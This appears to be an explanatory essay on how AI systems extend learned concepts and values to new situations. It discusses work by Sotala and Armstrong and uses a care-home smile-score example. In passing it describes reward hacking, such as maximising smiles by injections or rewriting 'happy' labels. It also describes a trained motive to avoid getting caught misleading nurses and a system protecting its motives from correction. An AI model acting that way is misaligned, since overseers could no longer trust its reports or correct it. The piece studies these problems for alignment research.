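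Suppressing a cue can also reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. On the emoji task, accuracy with the original pattern of emojis fell from 96.1% to 92.6%. In the care home, a smile is real though imperfect evidence of contentment, so a network that ignored smiles would do worse on photographs with few other clues.

To build the ties, people have to know the spurious feature and how to change it without changing what they value. An earlier method, RRM, avoids the need to know the feature by treating two replies written for other prompts as a tie. But such replies usually differ in more than spurious features, so Moya and colleagues' theory does not cover them. The researchers describe the case of an unknown feature as an open problem.

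### Extending a concept by what it is for

All these methods collect more verdicts about a concept, but in some new situations people have no verdict yet, as with land ownership when aeroplanes arrived. Sotala proposes that people form concepts as tools for getting what they value. When such a situation adds a new dimension to a concept, they should therefore choose the extension that best serves their existing values.

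Sotala guesses that aircraft were allowed to fly over private land because a plane at sufficient height doesn't harm the landowner, flying would be nearly impossible if pilots needed every owner's permission, and nobody could have enforced a ban before radar. In Flatland, whether someone may pass over the forbidden rectangle depends on why it was forbidden. If it contains monsters that eat Flatlanders, the inhabitants can ask whether the monsters could reach someone passing overhead.

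Sotala compares an AI told to stay in a box to a physicist who learns that location is not well defined in quantum mechanics. The physicist doesn't conclude that jumping from a sixth-floor window is safe, because redefining location wouldn't prevent the injury. Similarly, an AI would keep its reward defined over its old model of the world and reclassify concepts in whichever way earned the most of that reward. Sotala hasn't worked out a rigorous version of this idea.

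In the discussion, one commenter objected that this only moves the difficulty, because developers would have to specify a reward in terms of a crude early model of the world, and that reward would have to remain correct when the system became far more intelligent. For instance, an AI rewarded for staying in a box might satisfy the rule in some perverse way. Sotala agreed that this was a key problem. He imagined giving an AI a "childhood" in which its abilities would grow gradually while people gave it feedback, but conceded that this would not work if its abilities grew too fast.

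The commenter also pointed out that the reward must respond to good outcomes the AI believes it has brought about, not ones it merely imagines. Another commenter doubted that reward explains most concepts, since the brain also links things because they occur together. Sotala had added a similar caveat.

The care home example shows why the first objection is the most serious. If the system's reward is the smile score, it gets the most reward by extending "contentment" to include fixed smiles. Sotala's method would help if the system also had other values that the injections would harm. The method can use other concepts to repair one that is wrong, but it can't repair a whole set of values that went wrong together.

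### Several candidates for one goal

Armstrong's concept extrapolation does not require choosing a single extension of a concept immediately. In the AXRP interview, he treats model splintering, the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal, as a matter of degree. A car in a new colour is plainly still a car, while "temperature" split into two concepts, the physicist's relation between energy and entropy and the way warmth feels. Moral concepts can survive large changes, as when people extended "all men are created equal" to votes for women.

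Armstrong's main example is an AI rewarded for images labelled "happy". In training, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces have "sad". The AI then learns to change the text, so it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face. Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark in which a system has to detect that the expression and the text no longer match, and generate several possible interpretations of its reward. People could then choose whether the reward should depend on the face or the text.

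There may be far more than two candidates. Suppose a classifier learns from images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, that are always both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a single curve of either zero would separate the training images equally well. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one show that the two digits can differ, so the system can learn from them which candidates to consider. Unlabelled images also cost little to collect. But if an AI's new abilities separate two features, there may be no existing image that shows the separation.

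Armstrong also suggests combining the candidates cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms, which makes large gains count for less and severe losses count for more. In the care home, suppose the candidates are the smile score (10 + 9x) and well-being (10 − 6x), where x is the amount spent on faces. Their plain sum is 20 + 3x, so a maximiser spends all 10 on faces and well-being falls to −50. The sum of their logarithms is highest at x ≈ 0.28, where the smile score is 12.5 and well-being is about 8.3.

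The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that some candidate extensions conflict. Someone's wish for a high bank balance could extend as "always high", or as "high until a certain date, then low". After that date, no balance satisfies both. Armstrong replied that the cautious combination was a placeholder, and that people who wanted such a reversal would show some sign of it. Without such a sign, he would ignore these candidates, as people ignore "grue". This is sensible, but it requires the system to share people's sense of which changes are relevant.

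He is more hopeful about the standard worry that an AI trained on videos of happy people would fill the universe with such videos. That goal fits the training data best, but he strongly believes that the happiness of real people would be among the next simplest explanations of the data. If developers could rule out goals that concern only the data, they might be close to the intended goal. He says he hasn't proved this.

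There is little experimental evidence. The 2023 *CoinRun* study, which Armstrong co-wrote, reports that an agent using concept extrapolation solved the CoinRun problem without any new reward information in the changed levels. This is encouraging because the ordinary agent mostly ignored the coin. But a coin and the end of a level are easy to tell apart, and the agent never has to settle a question on which people are undecided.

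### Naive, guided and explicit generalisation

Armstrong has since broadened his claim. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that most failures of AI alignment are failures to extend values to new situations. He divides the ways a system can generalise into three:

- In naive generalisation, the system applies its existing categories to whatever it meets, like the classifier that called huskies in snow wolves.
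- In guided generalisation, people keep watching and correcting it, so the good judgement comes from them.
- In explicit generalisation, the system extends concepts reliably by itself, and human oversight helps but is not essential.

Armstrong wants explicit generalisation for values. He thinks people do this by noticing that a situation doesn't fit, picking out the concepts that matter in it, and weighing them to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at the weighing but weaker at the first two steps.

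Armstrong's example adapts the story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described someone gripping one of "his fellows" by the neck and arguing that the fellow was not human because he was small, pale and a bit stupid. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered that the fellow was human. Its answer mentioned Plato and the chicken, but not the possibility that the fellow was a chicken. A single prompt, which Armstrong admits was misleading, shows little about how often models fail this way, but it illustrates how a judgement can depend on which features someone chose to describe.

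Explicit generalisation is also risky. Armstrong expects a system that can extend values well to be better at extending factual concepts too, which would make it more capable. He accepts this risk because he thinks alignment will need the ability anyway, and he would rather developers built it into weak systems than added it to powerful ones. His argument assumes that guided generalisation won't be enough, either because people can't correct a system fast enough or because it never learns from their corrections how to generalise alone.

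### Keep correcting, or let values settle

Even when people can keep correcting a system, it isn't clear that they should. Each update brings the system's motives closer to whatever produces the feedback, including the mistakes. Suppose a system starts with a motive to avoid misleading the nurses. A motive to avoid getting caught misleading them would earn slightly more approval, since the two lead to different behaviour only when the nurses wouldn't notice. Enough training on approval may turn the first motive into the second.

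Predictable mistakes add up here as they do when a network has too many labels. Suppose a network's starting odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of "contentment" over "what the nurses write", and one in 100 of the nurses' answers is a mistake that only "what the nurses write" predicts. Each answer then shifts the odds towards "what the nurses write" by about 6% on average, and it becomes the favoured concept after about 120 answers. Nobody knows the starting odds in a real network, so nobody could calculate when to stop.

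Another problem with stopping at a fixed time is that the network may learn the worse motive, "don't get caught", first. People show annoyance when they catch someone misleading them, so this motive is closely tied to something the learner can observe.

It may be better to block some updates and allow others. Human compassion seems to work somewhat like this. People learn what distresses others mostly from those in front of them, but most keep caring about friends who are far away and could never complain. A care-home system might update its concept of contentment only after a nurse has examined a resident in person.

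A capable system might also protect its own motives, much as someone avoids cigarettes to avoid craving them. That would be welcome if its motives were good, but otherwise it would prevent people from correcting them. The motives it protected could depend on the order in which it learned them.

Letting values settle creates a different problem, because the concepts behind them still have to apply to new situations. Suppose an implant could make residents feel at peace whatever happened to them. A person wondering whether this was contentment would consider it from several angles and notice their own reactions. A system with a fixed concept might have only a set of associations, some of which fit the implant and some of which don't. People may overestimate how well words such as "flourishing" will carry over to new cases, because they draw on their whole moral sense when they apply them.

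Defenders of current language models reply that these models already use what people have written about morality to reason sensibly about many strange cases. They add that culture and argument, more than instinct, turned people against slavery, and that a model can learn from both. The sceptics answer that most strange cases people put to a model have appeared in fiction, so they aren't really new to it. They also expect further reinforcement learning to weaken the influence of human writing. Good answers to familiar cases don't settle this disagreement, and truly unfamiliar cases are hard to write.

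Armstrong's view lies between the two positions. In the AXRP interview, he contrasts replacing a system's goal whenever people object with extending the goal so that, in hindsight, the system seems to have been learning the same values throughout. A system with an extended goal would treat feedback as evidence about those values and discount unreliable feedback. This is attractive, but the system would first need to know which feedback to trust. Until it does, developers have good reason to keep accepting corrections from people who have examined a case carefully, and to be wary of training on quick approval.

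### Mistakes that nobody notices

People can correct only what they recognise as wrong. In the driving experiment, the agent trained with reasons depended on correct answers about unsafe clips. It still drove well when Kazantzidis and colleagues randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. When they falsified answers about unsafe clips, it withstood error rates of up to about 10% to some extent but failed above 15%. Those errors were random. A mistake that everyone makes in the same kind of case would be harder to detect, and a model that outputs what a human would believe would repeat it.

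More feedback can even reinforce such a mistake. Suppose each nurse has a 40% chance of recognising from a photograph that a resident is mildly sedated, and otherwise labels the resident content. If eleven nurses judge independently and the majority decides, the chance of the right label falls to about 25%. The system could ask about the right case, stay close to familiar situations and record everyone's reasons, and still learn to treat sedation as contentment. Checking the medication records would help the nurses more than looking at more photographs.
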